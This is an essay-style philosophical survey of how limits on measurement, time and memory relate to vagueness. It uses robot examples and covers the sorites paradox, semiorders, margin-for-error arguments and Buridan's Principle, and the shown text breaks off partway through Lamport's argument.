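# Vagueness and bounded computation: why agents with limited resources reason and decide imprecisely

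## What vagueness is and what limits an agent

Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary between the cases a concept applies to and those it does not. "Tall", "bald" and "heap" are standard examples. Philosophers have mostly studied vagueness as a feature of language and logic. Another line of thought connects it to the limits of the people, animals and machines that use concepts. They measure with error and have little time to think and limited memory. On one version of this view, these limits make vagueness part of the decisions agents face, and more care would not remove it.

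Suppose an operator tells a delivery robot to slow down whenever the pavement is "crowded". A stretch of pavement ten metres long and two metres wide is not crowded when it is empty, and is clearly crowded when 60 people stand evenly spaced across it (three per square metre). With 14 people evenly spaced, the operator may hesitate, and so may anyone she asks. This is a borderline case, one to which a concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

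The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates relative from absolute borderline cases. A case is borderline relative to a method of inquiry if that method cannot settle it but another might. In the encyclopedia's example, nobody can tell whether a boy is obese by looking at him, but his mother can get further by computing his body mass index. An absolute borderline case is one that no method could settle. If the robot's camera gives a blurred picture, the pavement may be a relative borderline case, because the robot can drive closer and count. If the robot knows there are exactly 14 people and where each one stands, and the question is still open, the case is absolute. Vagueness in the philosophers' sense concerns absolute borderline cases. The distinction matters for limited agents because a poor sensor or a short deadline most obviously produces relative borderline cases.

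Adding a middle category such as "fairly crowded" does not create sharp boundaries, because "fairly crowded" has no clear starting point. Russell (1923), in *Vagueness*, called the doubtful region around a word its penumbra and noted that the penumbra has no exact limits either. Philosophers now call this higher-order vagueness, though some, including Crispin Wright, think it is an illusion.

Vague concepts give rise to the sorites argument, which reaches an absurd conclusion through many steps, each too small to seem to matter. For the pavement it runs:

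- With 0 people, the pavement is not crowded.
- For any number n, if n people do not make it crowded, then n + 1 people do not make it crowded.
- Therefore 60 people do not make it crowded.

The name "sorites" comes from the Greek for "heap", and historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* lists three conditions for an argument of this form. The cases must form a finite series ordered along a dimension that decides whether the concept applies (here, the number of people). Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly or not noticeably at all. The concept must be true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other. The argument depends on tolerance, the apparent rule that a tiny difference between cases never changes whether a vague concept applies.

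The obvious reply is to reject the middle premise. It deserves rejection anyway because, as the logician George Boolos pointed out about such premises, it implies the ludicrous conditional that if an empty pavement is not crowded, neither is one with 60 people. But in classical logic, rejecting it means accepting that there is some exact number n such that n people do not make the pavement crowded but n + 1 do, which few people believe. The robot has a similar practical problem. If pedestrians arrive one at a time, it has to change speed at some point, and wherever it does so, it treats two nearly identical pavements differently.

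Susceptibility to a sorites argument is better treated as evidence of vagueness than as its definition. *Sorites Paradox* warns against defining vagueness this way. If the argument is a fallacy, as most theorists think, someone may eventually explain the mistake so well that the argument no longer looks convincing, but "crowded" would be just as vague as before.

### What vagueness is not

Several other things that make an instruction hard to follow are easily mistaken for vagueness. One is uncertainty about facts. The robot may not know whether more than 20 people are standing around the next corner, but the question has a definite answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the phrase "two or four or six" as a case of uncertainty without vagueness, because the speaker leaves the number open but every possible number makes the statement clearly true or false. Probability theory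 suits cases like these. Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026), in *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, argue that it suits only these, because it presupposes well-defined propositions and so cannot express imprecision in the concepts themselves.

That may be too strict. In 1907 the mathematician Émile Borel proposed representing vague words with probabilities. In the cognitive science encyclopedia's example, the threshold for "tall" follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 185 cm counts as tall with a probability of about 0.84. But this is the probability of a well-defined event, that his height exceeds a randomly drawn threshold, and it does not obviously answer whether he is tall.

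An ambiguous word has separate meanings. If the operator says "slow down at the bank", she may mean the river or the building, and she can clear this up by saying which. She cannot do the same for "crowded", because saying she meant 15 people or more would replace the word with a new rule. Philosophers call such a replacement a precisification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness, people judge precisifications by their simplicity, their usefulness and how much ordinary usage they preserve, since truth does not determine which one is best. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead classifies vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity in which the precise readings lie very close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". Even under that classification, "bank" differs from a vague word because no chain of tiny steps leads from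 rivers to financial institutions, so there is no sorites argument between its two meanings.

Coarse descriptions are probably the easiest to confuse with vague ones, because everyday English uses "vague" for both. A coarse description lacks detail but still has sharp bounds. "Thirty-something" is coarse because it covers exactly the ages from 30 to 39, while "thirty-ish" is vague because it has no exact limits. Russell drew this distinction in his lecture, observing that many facts can verify a general statement, but that the statement is vague only if the range of those facts has no definite boundary. Later in the lecture, however, he defined a representation as vague when several different things could equally well correspond to it, as with a smudged photograph that might show Brown, Jones or Robinson. On that definition a small-scale map is vaguer than a large-scale one, though by the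 usual modern standard it is merely coarse.

Finally, measurement error can occur even when a rule is precise. Suppose the robot's rule is "slow down for 15 people or more", but its laser scanner reports 14 when there are 15. A better scanner could fix this. Real cases can mix error with imprecise definition. In 1923 the metre was defined as the distance between two marks on a rod in Paris at a certain temperature. Russell noted that nobody could measure the temperature exactly, which is measurement error. He also noted that the marks had width, so there was no exact distance between them to measure.

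### Where vagueness comes from

Most philosophers trace vagueness to meaning. On this semantic account, nothing in the way people use "crowded" settles whether 14 people make a pavement crowded. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in a 1902 dictionary entry that the uncertainty comes from indeterminacy in the speaker's habits of language, not from anyone's ignorance. The best-known development of this account is supervaluationism, which counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "The pavement is crowded or it is not" is then true at 14 people, though neither half is true on its own. An awkward consequence is that "some exact number of people is the largest that does not make the pavement crowded" is also true, though no statement that names a particular number as the largest is true.

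Epistemicists think that "crowded" has a sharp boundary and that nobody can know where it is. On this view, classical logic still holds, and the middle premise of the sorites argument is false. Timothy Williamson, the account's leading defender, holds that the boundary depends on the whole pattern of how speakers use the word, and that we can't know where it is because knowledge requires a margin for error. Critics object that this adds more mysteries. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the sorites presents the objection, the boundary is unknowable, the pattern of use that fixes it is not fully knowable, and the function from use to boundary seems unknowable too.

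A minority of philosophers think vagueness is in the world itself, a view often called ontic vagueness. They hold that a cloud has no exact edge, however precisely we describe it. Russell thought this view confused words with things. In 1978 Gareth Evans offered a short proof against vague objects. Suppose it is indefinite whether a is identical to b, although both names are precise. It is definite that a is identical to a. Then a has a property that b lacks, being definitely identical to a, so they must be different things after all. Defenders of vague objects still dispute the logical steps.

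The accounts disagree about whether an agent without limits would still face vagueness. If the semantic account is right, perfect sensors and endless computing time would leave the pavement with 14 people just as unclear. An epistemicist would expect an agent with unlimited knowledge to see the boundary. If objects themselves are vague, they would be vague for every agent, however powerful. So an argument that starts from an agent's limits fits most naturally with an epistemic account and needs an extra step to reach the other two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science favours a mixture for words, in which someone judging whether "Safia is tall" is usually unsure both of Safia's height and of where the threshold lies.

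### Decision problems and bounded agents

A decision problem has four parts: a set of options, a set of possible situations, the outcome of each option in each situation, and a ranking of the outcomes. The robot can keep its speed or slow down. The situations are the ways people might be standing on the pavement ahead. The outcomes include an on-time delivery, a late delivery and a collision, and the operator ranks them in roughly that order. An agent without limits would know the situation (or the exact probability of each one), work out what every option leads to, and choose the best option.

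A bounded agent has limited measurement, computing time, memory or vocabulary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, every agent with a body is bounded because its senses have finite resolution, its processing has a maximum speed, and its memory is imperfect. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) reports that the economist Roy Radner gave a similar list in 2000, counting observation, computation, memory, communication and delay as constraints or costs.

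- Measurement. Two states are indistinguishable to an agent if its measurements cannot tell them apart. They may still have different effects. Russell's example is two glasses of water that look the same, one wholesome and the other full of typhoid bacilli.
- Time. A pedestrian steps out, and the robot must brake or not within a second or so, whatever it has worked out by then.
- Computation. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered an agent that checks 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the task at about 1.4 × 10^42 checks, or 20 billion years on an ultra-fast supercomputer. (It describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is 2^140, the number of ways to mark 140 statements true or false.)
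- Information capacity. This is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent can carry from what it observes to what it does. If the robot's camera can send its motors only four different signals, the capacity is two bits per signal, however sharp the picture. People have narrow channels too: George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work suggests perhaps four.
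- Description. The operator has a finite vocabulary and limited patience, and "crowded" may be the best word she has for what worries her. This is the addition to Radner's list.

Philosophers disagree about how much these limits should matter to a theory of good decisions. Some think the theory should describe an ideal agent without these limits, which real agents should imitate as closely as they can. Others build the limits into the standard for a good decision. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) does this for software agents, drawing on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. It proposes that an agent behaves correctly if it decides reasonably given the information, time and resources it had. It adds that an agent must also decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in making a decision.

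### Zadeh on imprecise perception

Lotfi Zadeh, the engineer who introduced fuzzy sets (sets to which things can belong to a degree), wrote that perceptions are intrinsically imprecise because human sense organs, and ultimately the brain, have a "bounded ability" to resolve detail and store information. Since most real-world probabilities are perceptions of how likely something is, he concluded that they are imprecise too. His much-repeated sentence about perceptions appears in the abstract of *Computation with imprecise probabilities*, a paper for an IEEE conference in Las Vegas in July 2008, and again in Zadeh (2009), a book chapter in *Computation with Imprecise Probabilities*.

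The idea was already about a decade old. Zadeh (1998), in *Information Granulation and its Centrality in Human and Machine Intelligence*, used almost the same words to explain granulation, the grouping of things into clumps. Zadeh (1999), in *From Computing with Numbers to Computing with Words*, used them to explain fuzziness, where membership in a clump fades gradually. Russell had made a similar point in 1923, when he traced the penumbra of words to "our physiological constitution" and to different stimuli that produce indistinguishable sensations.

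Zadeh's sentence does not adequately support the move from granulation to fuzziness. Finite resolution and finite storage explain why an agent groups things together, but not why the groups have blurred edges. In Zadeh's own 1999 example, one can divide ages crisply into years, or fuzzily into "young", "middle-aged" and "old". A clerk who records only whole years discards detail to save space, yet the categories are still sharp. Zadeh's case for fuzziness also rests on the observation that human perceptions mostly have gradual edges (nobody can say exactly where the neck ends). This is plausible for people, but it does not show that every bounded agent must be like them.

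Zadeh's 1999 paper gives four reasons for computing with words instead of numbers, and only three of them suggest that the agent has no choice. The values may not be known precisely enough for numbers, numerical methods may be unable to solve the problem, or a concept, such as causality, may be too complex to define by numerical criteria. The fourth reason is that precision is sometimes unnecessary, as in parking a car, where a driver can exploit the room for error. Critics doubted even the first three reasons. Zadeh quotes a Berkeley colleague, William Kahan, who said in 1975 that he could not think of any problem that ordinary logic would not solve better.

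### Three claims

The thesis that limits make vagueness part of an agent's decision problem combines three claims. Someone could accept the first and reject the rest.

1. The limits make some imprecision unavoidable. Is this true, or could an agent always remove the imprecision with a better sensor or a little more thought? To support the claim, an argument has to show that some imprecision remains on any finite budget.
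2. The imprecision is true vagueness. Is it, or is it only error or coarse detail? A robot with a noisy scanner and a sharp threshold of 15 people makes mistakes, but its rule has no borderline cases. Zadeh's sentence leaves this question open.
3. The vagueness belongs to the statement of the decision problem, and not only to the agent's solution. Does it? If the situations are exact arrangements of people, and "crowded" is just a label the robot uses to save effort, then the problem is precise and only the robot's way of handling it is vague. If the operator cannot say what she wants avoided except by using the word "crowded", the vagueness is there before the robot computes anything.

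## Limited measurement and cases too close to tell apart

Suppose a device has two temperature probes and a lamp that lights when their readings differ by one degree or more and otherwise stays dark. The lamp stays dark when the probes are in water baths at 20.0 and 20.6 degrees, and also when the baths are at 20.6 and 21.2 degrees. It lights when they are at 20.0 and 21.2 degrees.

For someone who has only this device, two baths are indistinguishable when the lamp stays dark. A relation is transitive if, whenever it links x to y and y to z, it also links x to z. "Exactly as hot as" is transitive, but "indistinguishable by this lamp" is not, because it links 20.0 to 20.6 and 20.6 to 21.2 but does not link 20.0 to 21.2. A long enough row of baths can therefore lead from ice water to boiling water with each bath indistinguishable from its neighbours, and such a row is enough for a sorites argument.

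A better device has the same problem on a finer scale. If the lamp responds to a difference of a tenth of a degree, the problem arises with baths at 20.00, 20.06 and 20.12 degrees. For any smallest detectable difference δ above zero, it arises with temperatures x, x + 0.6δ and x + 1.2δ, so no finite improvement removes it for a continuous quantity. But a camera good enough to pick out individuals can count 14 people on a pavement exactly, because people come in whole units.

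The pattern also depends on the device comparing things. A digital thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree shows 20 for the coolest bath and 21 for the other two. "Shows the same number" is a transitive relation, and it sorts temperatures into blocks with abrupt edges at 20.5, 21.5 and so on. The thermometer gives different readings for 20.49 and 20.51 but the same reading for 20.51 and 21.49. Finite resolution alone therefore doesn't make indistinguishability non-transitive.

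### Semiorders

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dealt with the same problem for preferences. Utility theory generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that options fall into classes of equally good ones. This would require people to discriminate perfectly between utilities. In Luce's best-known example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

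A semiorder is an ordering that allows for this. In its simplest form, each item has a value f on some scale, and x is noticeably greater than y exactly when f(x) ≥ f(y) + δ, where δ is a fixed threshold. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later showed that, for a finite set of items, such a scale exists whenever the relation meets three conditions. For the baths they are:

- No bath is noticeably hotter than itself.
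- If x is noticeably hotter than y, and z is noticeably hotter than w, then x is noticeably hotter than w or z is noticeably hotter than y.
- If x is noticeably hotter than y, and y is noticeably hotter than z, then for any bath w, either x is noticeably hotter than w or w is noticeably hotter than z.

The last condition means, for example, that no bath looks the same as both a 20-degree bath and a 22-degree bath. Under these conditions "noticeably hotter" is transitive, though "looks the same" need not be. The lamp also gives a definite result for every pair of baths, so a semiorder is a precise relation with no borderline cases of its own.

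Someone with the lamp can learn more by combining comparisons. The baths at 20.0 and 20.6 look the same when compared directly, but the bath at 21.2 lights the lamp when compared with the bath at 20.0 and not when compared with the one at 20.6. With unlimited reference baths, this method would separate any two temperatures, however close, but with only a few it sorts temperatures into blocks with exact edges, much like the rounding thermometer. So the non-transitive relation describes what an agent can tell from one comparison at a time. An agent may be able to work out more by combining its comparisons, though limited memory or time may prevent it from combining many.

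### Knowledge without a partition

Economic models of information usually start from a partition, which divides the possible states into groups that do not overlap. The agent learns only which group contains the true state. The rounding thermometer fits this description, but single comparisons with the lamp do not. Economists have found it hard to give vague knowledge a formal meaning in standard models. *Vague Knowledge* (Xiao, 2025) gives it one by dropping transitivity.

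In Xiao's model, every state is indistinguishable from itself, and if x is indistinguishable from y, then y is indistinguishable from x, but the relation may not be transitive. Each state's group contains all the states the agent cannot tell apart from it. If the three baths are a (20.0 degrees), b (20.6) and c (21.2), the group of a is {a, b}, the group of b is {a, b, c}, and the group of c is {b, c}. These groups overlap, so they do not form a partition.

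How well the agent can apply any set of states X as a label depends on these groups. The lower set of X contains the states whose whole group lies inside X, so the agent can be sure that X applies. The upper set contains the states whose group overlaps X at all, where the agent cannot rule X out. X contains the lower set and lies inside the upper set. If the lower and upper sets are the same, X is sharp for this agent. Otherwise, the states in the upper set but not the lower set form a region of doubt.

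Overlapping groups might seem too messy to tell the agent anything, but one of Xiao's two propositions is that vague knowledge is still informative. The three baths illustrate it if X is {a}. The lower set is empty, since the agent can never be sure that the bath is a. The upper set is {a, b}, so when the bath is c, the agent can rule out a. (The choice of X matters. If X is {a, b}, the upper set contains all three baths, and the agent can never rule X out.)

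In Xiao's other proposition, an agent can express its knowledge in a precise statement if indistinguishability is transitive, because every group is then sharp. If indistinguishability is non-transitive, groups can have blurred boundaries. For example, the group of a is {a, b}, but its lower set is only {a} and its upper set is {a, b, c}. Xiao concludes that vague knowledge "can only be faithfully expressed through vague communication", and offers this as a reason people use so much natural language and qualitative reasoning.

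That conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover every group. Add a fourth bath, d, at 30.0 degrees, which the lamp distinguishes from all the others:

| True state | Group | Lower set of the group | Upper set of the group | Sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (20.0) | {a, b} | {a} | {a, b, c} | No |
| b (20.6) | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | Yes |
| c (21.2) | {b, c} | {c} | {a, b, c} | No |
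| d (30.0) | {d} | {d} | {d} | Yes |

The group of d is sharp, and so is the group of b. A group is sharp exactly when no state outside it looks the same as any state inside it. An agent in state d can say "30 degrees" and express everything it knows without vagueness.

The December 2025 version of the paper, which Xiao revised in January 2026, argues the non-transitive half of the proposition only by saying that a blurred group is possible. It's easy to prove the slightly stronger claim that non-transitivity guarantees at least one blurred group, though it need not blur every group. If indistinguishability is non-transitive, there are states x, y and z such that x looks like y and y looks like z, but x does not look like z. Then y is in the group of x, but y's group contains z, which is outside the group of x. So y is not in the lower set, and the group of x is blurred.

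Even a blurred group is not obviously vague in the philosophers' sense. The region of doubt around {a, b} is exactly {b, c}, whereas the borderline cases of a word like "crowded" seem to have no sharp boundary.

Xiao's model also needs some reason why the agent cannot use its knowledge of what it has ruled out to identify its state. The agent can rule out c when it is in state a, but not when it is in b or c. If it noticed that it had ruled out c, it could work out that it was in a, and the blur would disappear. Williamson's argument about margins for error would supply a reason why the agent cannot reason this way.

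### Margins for error

Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, sets out Williamson's argument. Mr Magoo is looking at a tree and wondering how tall it is. He can be wrong by up to an inch either way. The argument uses whole inches and has these premises:

- The tree is 100 inches tall.
- Magoo knows that it is not 0 inches tall.
- Whatever Magoo knows is true.
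- If Magoo knows one thing, and knows that it implies another, he knows the other thing too.
- If the tree is i + 1 inches tall, Magoo does not know that it is not i inches tall. Magoo knows this about himself.
- If Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it. Philosophers call this positive introspection, or the KK principle.

Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, so by positive introspection he knows that he knows it. He also knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it was not 0 inches tall. So he can infer that it is not 1 inch tall. Repeating this reasoning, he comes to know that it is not 2 inches tall, not 3 inches tall, and eventually not 100 inches tall. But the tree is 100 inches tall, and nobody can know something false.

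One of the premises must be rejected. The margin for error comes from the idea that knowledge has to be safe from error. If the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo judges that it is not 101, he is right, but he could easily have made the same judgement about a 101-inch tree. He is right by luck, so he doesn't know that the tree is not 101 inches tall. Williamson keeps the margin and rejects positive introspection. In Xiao's terms, the agent in state a knows that the bath is not c, but it cannot rule out b, where it would not know this. So it doesn't know that it knows, and it can't use its own knowledge to work out that it is in a.

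In Dutant's simple model of Williamson's view, Magoo knows that a tree is not 90 inches tall only if it is at least 92 inches tall (or at most 88). Each further level of knowledge requires a difference of one more inch, so he knows that he knows this only if the tree is at least 93 inches tall (or at most 87). Even for a 100-inch tree, he has only 99 levels of knowledge that it is not 0 inches tall. Dutant finds this limit hard to accept because it applies to every possible agent with inexact knowledge, however idealised.

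Others have criticised the margin principle itself. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the case for it fails when the quantity is the same in every situation that could easily have arisen. For illustration, suppose that trees of this species always stop growing at exactly 100 inches. Then Magoo could not easily have been looking at a fully grown tree of 101 inches, so his judgement that the tree is not 101 inches tall is safe. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that margins apply to what an agent learns from one inexact perception, not to everything the agent knows. The example of the reference baths gives this some support, since someone who combines several comparisons can know things that no single comparison reveals. Dai (2026), in a conference talk, traced the margin principle to two assumptions. Dai wants to restrict the first,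 that nobody can discriminate between things that differ by a just-noticeable difference, and considers the second, gradualness, incompatible with the data.

Even if the margin survives, it doesn't make the tree's height vague. The tree in the example has an exact height, and a good tape measure would show whether it is 100 or 101 inches. Williamson also points out that the argument would work even if "knows" were perfectly precise. To explain vague words, Williamson appeals to a different kind of nearby error, and better measurement of trees would not remove the ignorance it causes. If people had used "tall" slightly differently, its boundary would have been somewhere else, but a speaker insensitive to such shifts would have made the same judgement.

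### Separating perceptions from reports

In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern accepts that reports of sameness are non-transitive but argues that indistinguishability can be transitive. His example is a robot that tastes coffee with a sensor that reads 0 for a cup with 0 to 9 grains of sugar, 1 for 10 to 19 grains, and so on. If nothing else affected its judgments, the robot would have a partition like the rounding thermometer's, and it would distinguish 9 grains from 10.

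Halpern then makes the sensor unreliable. For a cup with n grains, the reading can be any whole number from (n − 4)/10 to (n + 4)/10, with both ends rounded down. For a cup with 8 grains, the sensor may read 0 or 1. Readings of the same cup can therefore differ, but by at most one. So it makes sense for the robot to report two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most one, since they might contain the same amount of sugar.

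This rule makes the reports non-transitive. Cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains always give readings of 0, 1 and 2. The robot reports the 5-grain and 15-grain cups as equally sweet, and the 15-grain and 25-grain cups as equally sweet, but the 5-grain and 25-grain cups as different. It always reports cups one grain apart as the same. Halpern says that it always reports cups at least 18 grains apart as different, but the paper's formula gives 28. For example, cups with 6 and 24 grains are 18 grains apart but can give readings of 1 and 2, which the robot would report as the same.

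The relation "produced the same reading" is still transitive, but it holds between tastings, not between amounts of sugar. Halpern describes a situation by both its objective state (the sugar in the cup) and the agent's subjective state (the reading and anything else that affects the agent's report). Two situations are indistinguishable to the agent if its subjective state is the same in both, so indistinguishability is transitive.

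This adds clarity, but it doesn't show that Luce or Xiao made a mistake. They describe relations between things in the world, such as cups or baths, and those relations can still be non-transitive. Halpern shows where the non-transitivity comes from, which in the robot's case is sensor noise combined with a sensible rule for reporting despite the noise.

Halpern's model also blocks Williamson's argument. Suppose a cup has 16 grains and the sensor happens to read 2, a reading that a cup with 15 grains could never produce. If the robot knows how its sensor works, it knows that there are not exactly 15 grains. Williamson's margin for error principle implies that the robot can't know this, because 15 is right next to the true number.

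Magoo can be lucky in the same way. If the tree is 100 inches tall and he estimates 99, the tree must be 98, 99 or 100, so he knows that it is not 101. Dutant therefore attaches the margin to the estimate instead of the tree. If Magoo *estimates* that the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i. This keeps the idea that knowledge must be safe, but blocks the first step in the chain of inferences. Magoo can know that the tree is not 99 inches tall when it is 100, as long as his estimate is 101.

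Dutant disputes Halpern's assumption that an agent always knows its own subjective state exactly. Suppose Magoo can be wrong by an inch about his own estimate. He estimates that the tree is 100 inches tall, which rules out 98. But for all he can tell, his estimate might be 99, which would not rule out 98. So he knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall without knowing that he knows it. Whether a limited agent can use its own knowledge to remove the blur in Xiao's model therefore depends on how well it monitors itself. A robot that keeps an exact log of its sensor readings may monitor itself better than a person does.

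The two approaches agree more than this dispute suggests. Suppose "tall" means at least 180 cm, and the agent's estimate is always within 1 cm of the truth. In Halpern's model, the agent reports "tall" when its estimate is at least 181 cm. It is certain to do so only if the person's real height is at least 182 cm. Williamson's model, with a margin of 2 cm, classes the same people as clearly tall. A person between 180 and 182 cm is tall, but the agent may fail to report it. Halpern calls this a hallmark of vagueness.

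But in that example "tall" has a sharp boundary at 180 cm. Halpern calls a term "vague" if different people, or the same person at different times, apply it differently to the same case. This definition covers two kinds of disagreement that Halpern distinguishes. People may disagree about whether something is red because there is no objective standard for red, or about whether a stadium holds at least a specific number of people because they can't count them all. Only the first kind fits the stricter meaning of vagueness, since a careful count would settle the second.

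Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas (2005), in *Similarity, Approximations and Vagueness*, approach the same problem by starting with a sharp boundary. They define a heap as 100 grains or more and give a robot limited perception, so that it can't tell two piles apart if the smaller has at least 80% as many grains as the larger. The robot can classify piles of 125 grains or more as heaps with certainty, and piles of 79 or fewer as non-heaps. Everything from 80 to 124 is borderline, although by their formula 124 should already count as a clear heap. The uncertainty comes from the robot's limited perception, so a better sensor would shrink the borderline range towards the boundary at 100 grains.

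Halpern's treatment of ordinary heaps comes closer to true vagueness because it drops the fixed boundary. Whether a pile counts as a heap depends partly on the agent's subjective state, including how many times someone has already asked. If the experimenter removes grains one at a time, the agent will eventually stop saying "heap", but it need not always stop at the same number. Halpern suspects that people accept the sorites premise because they imagine being asked for the first time, and then again after one grain is removed. In that situation they probably wouldn't change their minds.

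### Categories that move when tested

An agent may also fail to find a boundary because the search itself moves it. In *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals*, Baumgaertner proves a result of this kind by comparing two simple systems, Waste and Recycle. Both represent "middle aged" by the examples 40, 47 and 50 and a rule that extends the category to five years below the lowest example and five years above the highest. So both start by counting ages from 35 to 55 as middle aged.

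Waste forgets each case after classifying it, while Recycle adds the case to its list. Given a 53-year-old, both systems classify the person as "middle aged", but 53 then becomes the highest example on Recycle's list, so its category stretches to 58. This flexibility is useful when conditions change. Baumgaertner describes football-playing robots whose fixed colour categories failed when the lighting changed, while a system that kept updating its categories could adapt.

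The drawback is that Recycle can't locate its own boundaries precisely. Baumgaertner assumes that it learns about its categories only by testing cases, that testing a case near the boundary moves the boundary, and that it can't switch off this updating. To find a boundary, it has to accept one case and then reject another. The smaller the gap between the two cases, the more precisely it has located the boundary. Let j be the smallest amount by which an update moves the boundary, and let k be the smallest step on the scale used for the search. The theorem is that if j ≥ k, Recycle can't locate the boundary to within a single step.

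Suppose, for contradiction, that the system accepts a case and then rejects a neighbouring case one step away. No case on the scale lies between them, so the accepted case was next to the boundary, and accepting it must have moved the boundary outwards by at least j. Since j is at least k, the boundary has now passed the neighbouring case, so the system will accept that case too, which contradicts the assumption. If the system starts by rejecting a case, the same reasoning applies to the opposite category, "not middle aged".

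Baumgaertner gives an example with a list of ages, 46, 48 and 50, and a rule that extends it by one year. The boundary initially lies between 51 and 52. Testing 51 adds it to the list, so the category now includes 52. The next age the system will reject is 53, so it can only place the boundary somewhere between 51 and 53. This difficulty may not arise on a coarser scale, which fits the fact that people find it easier to say in which decade middle age ends than in which minute. Categories that never update, such as "one hour", do not have this problem.

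This might explain why the sorites premise seems so convincing. To find a counterexample, someone would have to classify two neighbouring cases differently, and by the theorem a system like Recycle can't do that on a fine scale. People's categories do seem to move. Baumgaertner cites the suggestion that when patches change gradually between red and orange, the point at which a person switches words depends on the direction of the series.

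Baumgaertner concedes that, in the simple model, a patient questioner could lead Recycle upwards one year at a time until it classified everyone as middle aged. A more realistic system might forget old examples, or it might have a competing category "old" that limits how far "middle aged" can extend. Suppose such a system accepts 67 as middle aged but then classifies 68 as old. This briefly reveals a boundary, but classifying 68 as old may extend that category downwards, so that the system rejects 67 as middle aged if asked again.

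The theorem limits only one way of looking for a boundary. Recycle has a sharp boundary at every moment, and an engineer could read it from the system's memory. She could also make two copies of the system, ask one about 51 and the other about 52, and find the boundary without either question affecting the other's answer. People can't copy themselves, but software agents can often save their state and return to it. Baumgaertner claims only that if boundaries were sharp, people would probably be unable to locate them. So the result explains why concepts *seem* vague to those who use them, but leaves open whether they are vague.

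### Are a finite machine's concepts sharp inside?

A critic could generalise from Recycle to any robot with a finite memory. Such a robot has a finite number of possible readings and internal states, and its program produces a definite output for each combination (leaving aside how long a circuit may take to settle when its input is very close to a cut-off). Someone could in principle make an exact list of the combinations that make the robot answer "hot". On this view, the robot's concepts are sharp internally, and only their relation to the world is imprecise.

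Adding noise does not answer the critic. Suppose a robot labels water "hot" when its probe reads 21 degrees or more, and the probe's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree. The robot will call water hot about 16% of the time at 20.5 degrees, half the time at 21 degrees, and about 84% of the time at 21.5 degrees. An observer would see a smooth change, much as with Borel's probabilities for vague words, even though the robot has one exact cut-off. Gradual judgements are therefore weak evidence that a concept is vague. Letting the robot answer "I'm not prepared to say" does not help either because, as Halpern admits, one can then ask at what point it first gives that answer.

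The critic is right that the outputs are definite, but it doesn't follow that the concepts are sharp. The exact list contains states of the machine, whereas "hot" is supposed to classify water. If the robot's answers depend on what it has recently seen, it may call the same bath hot in the morning and not in the afternoon, even with a perfect probe. It then has a different boundary for each internal state, and it isn't clear why any one of them should count as the boundary of its concept. The critic could choose whichever boundary the robot is currently using, but that would be an odd way to count concepts, because Recycle would get a new concept of middle age each time it encountered someone outside its current examples.

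The objection would also apply to people. Human brains are physical systems, so there is presumably some fact (or some exact probability) about whether a given person would call a given pavement crowded at a given moment. If that made a concept sharp, "crowded" would be sharp for everyone who uses it, and ordinary words would not be vague. Even Williamson, who believes in sharp boundaries, would reject this argument for them, because one speaker's answer at a given moment can be wrong about where the community's boundary lies.

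A finite machine can have vague concepts, but its limited sensors may contribute little to their vagueness. Suppose a robot is told to keep a swimming pool at 21 degrees or above. With perfect probes, it could always tell whether the water was warm enough. If it were told to keep the pool "comfortable" instead, it might still have no answer to whether the water was comfortable, even though it knew the exact temperature.

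## Yes-or-no decisions about continuous quantities under a deadline

A robot with perfect probes and as much time as it needed could find out whether a swimming pool was warmer or cooler than 21 degrees. If it has to decide by a deadline whether to turn the heater on or leave it off, there may be some temperatures at which it can't decide in time, because temperature varies continuously and the robot has only two options.

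In *Buridan's Principle*, written in 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) argued that no fixed time limit is long enough for every input if a decision, of any kind, has separate possible outcomes and depends on a continuous range of inputs. Lamport named the principle after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, whose name is attached to a puzzle about a donkey that stands exactly halfway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either one.

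### The donkey and the railway crossing

Put one bale at position 0 on a line and the other at position 1. The donkey starts at x, and A_t(x) is its position t seconds later. Lamport's argument has four steps:

1. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1.
2. The donkey is a physical system, so A_t(x) is a continuous function of x. A small enough change in where it starts makes only a small change in where it is t seconds later.
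3. A continuous function that takes the values 0 and 1 also takes every value in between. So from some starting point, the donkey is still between the bales after t seconds.
4. By continuity, the same is true of all starting points close enough to that one.

Since t can be any length of time, it can be long enough for the donkey to starve.

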